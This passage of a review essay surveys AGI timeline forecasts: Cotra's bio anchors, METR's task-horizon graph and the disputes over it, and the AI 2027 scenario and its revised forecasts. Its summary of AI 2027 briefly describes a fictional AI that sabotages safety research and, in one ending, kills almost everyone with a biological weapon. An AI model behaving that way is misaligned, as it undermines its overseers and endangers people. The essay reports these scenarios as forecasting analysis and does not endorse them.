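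The same discussion shows that some people held short timelines before the report. A participant described a 2017 exercise at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in which eight people drew their forecasts for AGI without seeing one another's. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle value was 2034, 16 years earlier than Cotra's 2050.

*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* also includes a comment by someone who worked on Davidson's model, saying that its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Colleagues could therefore have been shortening their timelines because of that argument well over a year before outsiders could read it.

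### What the model got wrong, and what replaced it

Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were good. Superforecasters asked in 2022 expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, far below the $1 billion that Cotra had forecast for 2025. Her serious mistake was about algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. The true figure was about 200%, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. Because of this and smaller errors, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, when it actually grew 10.7 times.

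Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. In 2022 a commenter on her update asked whether efficiency was doubling every year.

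In a rough calculation, the faster growth rate moves the forecast from 2041 to 2031. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ takes about 21 years at 3.6 times a year and about 11 years at 10.7 times. Cotra's median was later than both dates, partly because she expected spending to hit its limit. Alexander reports that when John Crox put updated figures into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030.

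Yudkowsky was thus right that 2050 was too late and that growth in knowledge was the hard part to forecast. But AI has gone far beyond GPT-3 without the new paradigm he expected. It has kept improving through larger training runs and better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed. The anchors remain untested, and Alexander acknowledges that their apparent success may be luck.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that the model was overconfident because it used single values for how fast computing prices fell and algorithms improved. Using a range of values would have given more weight to dates around 2030, which many forecasters now treat as central.

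Few people now base their forecasts on the brain. Forecasters can instead observe what AI systems do and how quickly that is changing. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

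## The trend in how long a task AI can complete

Since 2025, many forecasters have started from a graph by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It plots each leading model's task horizon, the length of task it can complete, against the model's release date. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so on a logarithmic scale the points lie near a straight line, which forecasters can extend to predict future horizons. To predict when AI could, say, automate AI research, they must also decide how long a task it would need to be able to complete, and that decision can change the predicted date by years.

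### How METR measures a task horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. It used 170 tasks, mostly in software. Sixty-six of them, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. The other seven are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours.

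METR hired professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average and timed them on the tasks. It recorded more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers estimated. AI agents (models with tools for running programs) then tried each task about eight times. METR counted each run as a success or a failure, using human performance as the pass mark when a task had a graded score.

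Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to this decline:

P(success) = σ[β(log *h* − log *t*)], where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

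Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of around 0.86. With that value, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 17 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result.

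A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

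METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to it, as a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues tried real repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI agents performed as expected from the contractors' times. A task that is an hour long on METR's scale may therefore take someone who knows the project only a few minutes.

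### From a horizon to a date

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. When Kwa and colleagues published their paper, the best model's horizon was about an hour. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). Progress seemed to have sped up in 2024 and 2025, although they had only seven leading models from those years to judge by. In August 2025 Redwood Research put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

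Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to tasks of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees become productive after about that long, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job's context as they do. A forecaster could just as reasonably choose a working year of 2,000 hours, or require 80% success.

The number of doublings needed is log₂(target ÷ current horizon). Starting from one hour in March 2025, the calculation gives:

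| Target | Doublings | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 7.4 | 52 months (July 2029) | 30 months (September 2027) |
| One year, 50% success | 11.0 | 77 months (August 2031) | 44 months (November 2028) |
| One month, 80% success | 9.7 | 68 months (November 2030) | 39 months (June 2028) |
| One year, 80% success | 13.3 | 93 months (December 2032) | 53 months (August 2029) |

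The 80% rows assume that the model's 80% horizon starts at 12 minutes. All eight dates come from the same graph, but they span more than five years. At the slower pace, choosing year-long tasks instead of month-long ones adds 25 months, and requiring 80% success adds 16.

Errors in the horizons themselves matter less. If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of ten, correcting the mistake would delay each date by 23 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster one.

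METR's data doesn't show which time horizon corresponds to AGI. Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI will reach a one-month horizon on software tasks, and they point out that this is narrower than being able to do any kind of month-long work. Forecasters have to choose a target horizon themselves, and they sometimes change it. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone would bring the milestone about six months closer.

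### Why so many forecasters used the same graph

Most AI benchmarks don't stay useful for long. A test that is hard enough for this year's models is usually far too hard for those of five years ago, and next year's may get nearly everything right. METR's scale, by contrast, covers AI systems from GPT-2 to recent agents. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an analysis of METR's results, credits the method with measuring very different tasks in the same unit, and takes the clarity of the trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

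Task length is also an easy unit to understand. Most people know roughly what a day's work is, unlike the 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in one of Cotra's anchors. METR adds new models to the graph every few months, and people can revise their timelines each time. Even forecasters who see faults in the graph rely on it. The AI Futures Project, for example, calls it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding.

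Some people in the community thought this reliance had gone too far. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, describes two popular safety researchers making "massive updates" within six hours of METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the graph's popularity shows how easily flawed research can win over experts when it looks rigorous and supports a widely accepted story. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* expresses concern that such forecasts have done more to get people talking than to inform them.

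Forecasters who study the graph and extend the line themselves aren't deferring to anyone, but they all rely on one organisation's tasks, so a flaw in those tasks would mislead them all.

The graph has also led people to expect slower progress. Redwood Research's forecaster had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, and the forecaster concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. People who wanted the graph only to confirm short timelines would have had little reason to conclude this.

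### The LessWrong dispute of 2025

The sharpest early criticism came in a LessWrong post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*. Its author thought METR's trend line had too few points to extrapolate from, and that people who already believed in AGI before 2030 had seized on it because other simple indicators, such as interest rates, past failed predictions and expert surveys, gave them little support. One reader found it inconsistent to reject METR's points as too few and then appeal to interest rates, which many things affect. The author replied that neither the trend line nor interest rates were reliable.

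Much of the argument was about how long a task AI would need to be able to complete. The paper's extrapolation put a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. The critic thought that inventing an important new idea takes at least a month and perhaps as long as a PhD, which suggested human-level AI between about 2030 and 2040. Another commenter replied that AI research contains many shorter tasks, so AI could speed it up long before it could complete a PhD. A third person thought that even a PhD might need only a one-week horizon, given good weekly feedback from a supervisor. The critic felt that a PhD was more like one integrated project.

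The critic also said it was circular to argue that AI will bring AGI sooner by speeding up research. AI that writes code will hasten AGI only if rapid trial and error in engineering leads to AGI, which is the point in dispute. The critic added that any help from existing coding tools should already show up in the trend. A defender answered that in about five years, such engineering had taken AI from being unable to hold a conversation to writing programs. This fairly answers the charge of circularity, because past success is evidence that the method works. But it doesn't show that the method will lead to AGI, and METR's graph can't show that either.

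Two of the people the critic had in mind, who helped write *AI 2027*, joined the discussion. One said that they had almost finished the scenario before METR's paper came out. This writer said the graph was a slight relief and moved them towards later dates, though most of the change in their median from 2027 to 2028 had other causes. The two writers' short timelines did not come from the graph, even if it later helped others reach similar ones.

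Another commenter, sympathetic to the critic, found it hard to talk people out of believing that AGI was coming. They compared the debate to politics and thought frightened people were scaring each other further. The critic agreed that the post had been too combative. When asked what would change their mind, the critic said mainly new insights from AI, but that it would also count if METR's results held up. In 2026, the critic added a note at the top of the post saying "It looks like I was wrong!", without specifying which claims were wrong. METR's trend had continued and sped up since the post was written.

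### Faster growth and too few long tasks

The shortage of data got worse as models improved. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. A few unusually easy or hard tasks could noticeably change a model's score.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the recent trend became steeper:

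| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of the difference came from METR's change of tasks. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made progress between them look faster. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The AI Futures Project then listed the switch to Time Horizon 1.1, for which METR had measured old models again, among its reasons for shortening its forecasts in April.

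One of the original paper's main authors had already described the method's limits in a January 2026 note published by METR (2026). The author still believed the core results but thought many people overstated how precise the measurements were.

The next models soon reached the limit of what METR could measure reliably. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how that soon began to look too low. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), compared with about five for its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, but by March she expected horizons of over 100 hours by the end of the year and doubted that METR could build enough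 long tasks to measure them. In May, METR noted on its graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that METR's intervals are so wide that those for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. Kwa and colleagues had already partly answered this complaint. If METR's tasks of a certain length happen to be easy for AI, every model's estimated horizon will be too long. These errors largely cancel when models are compared, so the slope of the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

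A later reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could still make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift a forecast by about five months if the doubling time is four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time.

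### Tidy tasks and messy work

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results. In May 2025, when AI's horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI asked why there wasn't more automation, given that most emails take less than an hour to write. Part of METR's answer is that its horizons apply mainly to software. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

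Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task was novel or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved about as quickly on them as on tidier ones. If that holds for real work, messiness would delay automation but not stop it. However, even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, and METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole.

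In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies to argue that the gap between METR's horizons and those for real work is enormous. At 80% success, METR's trend implied horizons for the same models that were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if internal horizons grew as fast as METR's, real work would lag by 20 months at a four-month doubling time or 35 months at a seven-month one. Naam contends that internal horizons are growing much more slowly, at least at OpenAI between June and October 2026. Slower growth would be a more serious problem for short timelines than the gap itself.

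It is too early to be confident of this. Four months is a short period, and Naam's comparison uses horizons extrapolated from an index of many benchmarks, not METR's measurements. Naam acknowledges other objections, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead. The companies' experienced staff may also work much faster than METR's contractors, so the same task might count as shorter inside OpenAI than on METR's scale.

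METR has since tried to test messier work directly. In November 2026, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

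Companies can train models on mathematics and code by rewarding answers that a program confirms are correct. They can't easily do the same for choosing research questions, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. A forecaster who expects AI to take over research entirely therefore needs a reason to think that AI's judgement about what to research will catch up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI with weak judgement can still speed up research that humans direct.

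### Exponential or faster growth

The original paper found that an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Forecasters have since had to decide whether the recent speed-up is temporary, permanent or the start of further acceleration. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It included one projection that continued at that pace and another that returned to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026.

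There is good reason to think that doubling times will eventually shrink. People don't need a whole new set of abilities to go from one-year projects to two-year projects, so an AI with the relevant abilities might not either. Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon, which doubling at a steady rate would never reach. AI that automates research could also speed up the trend, while slower growth in computing power could slow it.

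GPT-5's results at first seemed to favour slower growth. A reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called its 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, which showed four hours by the end of 2025. Time Horizon 1.1 later raised GPT-5's 50% horizon to more than three and a half hours, so some of the apparent shortfall came from the old tasks.

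Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal steps for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming equal steps. It found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

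GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was about four minutes, so some of the rapid growth over the next two years came from crossing this easy stretch. That can't explain the growth since early 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes. Exponential and faster-than-exponential curves differ most at horizons of days and weeks, beyond the 16 hours that Time Horizon 1.1 can measure reliably.

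## Scenario documents and their revised forecasts

Extending METR's trend gives a date by which AI might do month-long tasks, but it doesn't predict what AI companies and governments would do then. Some forecasters have written stories about that. The best-known one, *AI 2027*, drew almost a million visitors in its first weeks. The year in its title was earlier than its main authors' median dates.

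In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about risks from AI, Lifland explained why the team chose this form. Plenty of people had said AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked out how, step by step. A story also feels more real than an abstract argument, and people are more likely to finish it. A probability distribution gives more information about dates, but it gives readers no events to picture and is hard to repeat to a friend.

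### Two documents that pointed to 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AGI by 2027 was plausible. A 2025 newspaper column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, calls it a manifesto and reports that it was widely read in policy circles.

*AI 2027* followed in April 2025. Kokotajlo had also worked at OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the project as his promised sequel to a forecast he wrote in 2021. Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, joined them that summer, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked on computing power and security. Alexander then rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

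The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how events might unfold, and on comments from more than 100 people.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. In early 2026 its coding agents help it improve its algorithms 50% faster. By January 2027 AI has tripled the pace of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute only about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so tripling algorithmic progress while computing power grows as before would double the overall pace.

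In the scenario, AI takes over all coding in March 2027. It then takes over the rest of AI research, including deciding which experiments to run, and by December it far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task.

Meanwhile China steals one of OpenBrain's models, which makes the company reluctant to slow down. Its staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of executives and officials votes on what to do. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months and make the AI safe. The authors considered the first ending more likely.

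Lifland expects early automation of coding to go together with fast progress afterward. If AI can take over coding without much more computing power or many new algorithms, the later steps probably need less of both too. The same belief can therefore lead someone to expect both AGI soon and little time to react once coding is automated.

### How the story got its date

The team chose the date before building the model that supports it. When they began writing, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. He thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks, and that companies had barely started training it for those. He also couldn't find a benchmark whose trend suggested it would remain unsolved after 2027.

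By the time AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved a year later, and Lifland's was later still. Lifland told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting. The team kept 2027, which nearly all its members still saw as one of the most likely years. They used the forecasts published with the story mainly to explain their reasoning.

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per engineer on 5% of its computing power.

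Jurkovic and Lifland used two methods. The first extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability, from 15 minutes to the length a superhuman coder would need to handle. Jurkovic put that length at a month and a half and Lifland at ten years. The second method started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and added time for the difficulties of real work, such as huge codebases and vague instructions. Both methods accounted for AI speeding up research. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed its own estimates.

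| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizons, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | |
| RE-Bench and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Task horizons, revised May 2025 | 2029 | | |
| RE-Bench and gaps, revised May 2025 | 2030 | | |

Lifland's 80% interval for his overall judgement ran from 2026 to after 2050, so a careful reader of the supplement could have concluded that the forecast was 2033, or that it didn't point to any particular year.

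### A curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed criticism came from titotal, a computational physicist who writes on the EA Forum. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), titotal examined the code as well as the text and concluded that the model's basic structure had little justification.

The main target was one of the model's growth curves. Lifland gave 45% of his probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve on which each doubling of the task horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *α*, then *n* doublings take:

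*t* = *T* × [1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ] / *α*

However large *n* becomes, *t* never exceeds *T*/*α*. With the model's central values of 4.5 months and 10%, that limit is 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, wherever it started. The effect is easy to see if we leave out AI's help with research and count from March 2025:

| Horizon needed | Time needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time needed if each doubling takes 10% less time |
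|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's much higher requirement adds 28 months to Jurkovic's date on the steady curve and eight months on the accelerating curve. A Reddit user tested the full simulation by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

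The 10% figure mattered a great deal, yet the original model treated it as certain. METR's data couldn't establish whether it was right. Two accelerating curves that titotal fitted to the data matched it about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Lifland's case for acceleration resembles the one given earlier. He argues that skills such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes help with tasks of every length, so longer tasks require few new skills. titotal replied that AI learns from examples, which are much scarcer for long tasks. An amateur with tutorials might manage a one-week job but would need experience for a one-year job. Lifland's argument is plausible for very long tasks, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration should start or how strong it should be.

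titotal also found that the simulation didn't use the curve that the forecasters had fitted to RE-Bench scores. They had entered their own dates, which Lifland said the curve had informed. In addition, a graph on the website that appeared to show the model's prediction had not come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Alexander and Kokotajlo had both shared versions of this graph to show that new AI systems were on track.

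### The authors' reply

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes, apologised for the graph and dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and said their model was the least bad one available. They argued that leaving out an important influence because nobody had measured it would be worse than estimating it. Lifland had already revised the model in May after earlier feedback, and the new version still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

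Other readers divided along similar lines. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the scrutiny but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* reports having given the accelerating curve a probability of about zero when running the code, because it looked so suspicious. An EA Forum commenter objected to the "least bad" defence, arguing that a bad formal model can be worse than none, and cited the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

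One participant in the LessWrong discussion had never given the technical part much weight. They had been influenced by the fact that forecasters with good records found these dates plausible, which they pointed out is a different kind of evidence from a trend that anyone can extend. This reader was knowingly deferring to the forecasters. Many of the model's inputs came from the authors' intuitions, so someone who treated the model as independent support for those intuitions would have counted them twice.

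### Later dates in 2025, earlier ones in 2026

During the rest of 2025 the authors moved their forecasts later, largely because they found more faults in their modelling. One was a bug in how the model estimated AI's contribution to research between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. For a speed-up of 1.1 times at the start of that period and 8.5 times at the end, the authors intended the halfway value to be about 1.9, but the code gave about 3.1. Correcting this made the model's median about nine months later.

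In December they replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the old and new versions using Lifland's central estimates. The date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI before it automates coding completely. Three other changes added about a year each:

- new estimates for inputs such as the growth of task horizons
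- slower projected growth in computing power and research staff
- counting the computing power that experiments need

The group said these improvements had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. Kokotajlo still felt intuitively that coding would be fully automated within five years, but he mostly relied on the model.

The table shows how the two forecasters' medians moved. The last three rows are for the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone than AGI.

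| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

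The April 2026 change had more to do with new evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* adds METR's results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend seen since 2024. Both forecasters had estimated that task horizons doubled every five and a half months. Kokotajlo shortened this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo's lower requirement for an Automated Coder, described earlier, also contributed, though it was a judgement rather than a measurement. Continued predictions of early automation from some AI company researchers had a small influence.

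In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called the group's timelines only slightly shorter, but Kokotajlo's median moved from mid 2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's moved about half a year. The old and new dates are not strictly comparable, because the group now assumed that only technical limits would slow AI down. It had been unclear whether earlier forecasts allowed for government intervention, and the forecasters had made different assumptions.

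The August update also reduced the group's reliance on METR's graph by adding two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the authors prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In its simplest form:

Months until Automated Coder = *D* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

Here *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and *D* is the number of months it takes for uplift minus one to double. Kokotajlo estimated *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and *D* at five months, which gives about 21 months, or May 2028.

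Kokotajlo's choice of five months is an unusually well-documented case of deference. Surveys of Anthropic staff suggested about three and a half months, which would have put the Automated Coder in November 2027. He chose a longer figure partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher he respects, sensed that uplift was growing more slowly. In this case, trusting his peers delayed the arrival date in the simple forecast by six months.

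All three methods gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo and made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three people had each used one method independently.

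### What readers took from the title

The scenario attracted more attention than its authors had expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that 166,000 people had watched one interview about it within weeks, and that team members had spoken at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. titotal decided to examine the model only after a YouTube video about the scenario had reached millions of views. Recommendations within the safety community also helped the scenario spread. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay published by Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, was written by someone who had been telling lots of people to read it.

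These figures don't measure how many readers changed their timelines. Lifland believes many did, and in the right direction, by taking seriously the idea that AGI could come soon. He also told AXRP that the title made people focus on dates more than the team anticipated. Some readers fixated on exactly 2027, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median.

The press coverage of January 2026 is the clearest evidence of misunderstanding. A headline in the business magazine Inc. said that an expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027. In the scenario, that happens in 2030, and only in one of the endings. Several newspapers also attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo, because the AI Futures Project's website showed results based on Lifland's estimates by default. The project had labelled these results as Lifland's, but it switched the default to Kokotajlo's to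 prevent further confusion.

The team surveyed its members on the title, and Kokotajlo's favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like". He later thought "What Superintelligence Looks Like", his third choice, would have been better. A critic on LessWrong felt putting the year in the title had traded future credibility for short-term attention. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed it if the critic had objected before publication.

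### Whether detail misleads

Adding details to a story can only make it less likely to come true. If a scenario depends on five independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 17%. Yet people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario was a special case of the first group's.

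*AI 2027* contains many such details, and its authors knew that most of them would be wrong. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Readers who find the whole sequence convincing may therefore also be too confident about its date.

A forecaster who leaves out every unlikely event can also mislead people. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. A story that included only the most likely event each month would be too uneventful, and Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more surprises.

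Kokotajlo and colleagues also argue that concrete predictions let people check later who was right. AGI arriving in 2035 wouldn't prove that a median forecast of 2031 was unreasonable, but people can check in 2026 whether AI has made research 50% faster, long before they know when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo has used the scenario this way to adjust his own forecasts. In August he estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which suggested an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and he moved his forecast one month earlier as a result.

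By writing out the details, the team found problems it would have missed if it had only forecast dates. It tried to write a hopeful ending in which solving the safety problem took more than a few months, but couldn't find a realistic way for governments and companies to wait that long.

AI 2027 invited people who disagreed to write their own scenarios and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best. Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. Readers who wanted a detailed scenario with slower AI progress had far fewer to choose from.

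## Signals from inside AI companies

Public measures of AI progress, such as METR's task horizons, mostly describe models that companies have already released. Employees also see unreleased models and know how fast their company's research is going. Safety researchers therefore care what employees predict, although they usually hear the predictions without the evidence behind them. In November 2026, METR published an assessment based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, and several prominent forecasters shortened their timelines within days. The forecasters had to rely heavily on METR's judgement because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

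### What insiders know

Anthropic regularly tests how much each new model can speed up some training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not yet released, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anyone judging by the models on sale that month would have missed the latest gain.

Insiders also know which new algorithms have worked, how their company divides its computing power and what it expects of the next model. They can use AI more heavily than customers do, too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

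Even so, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of their recent speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

### How the information gets out

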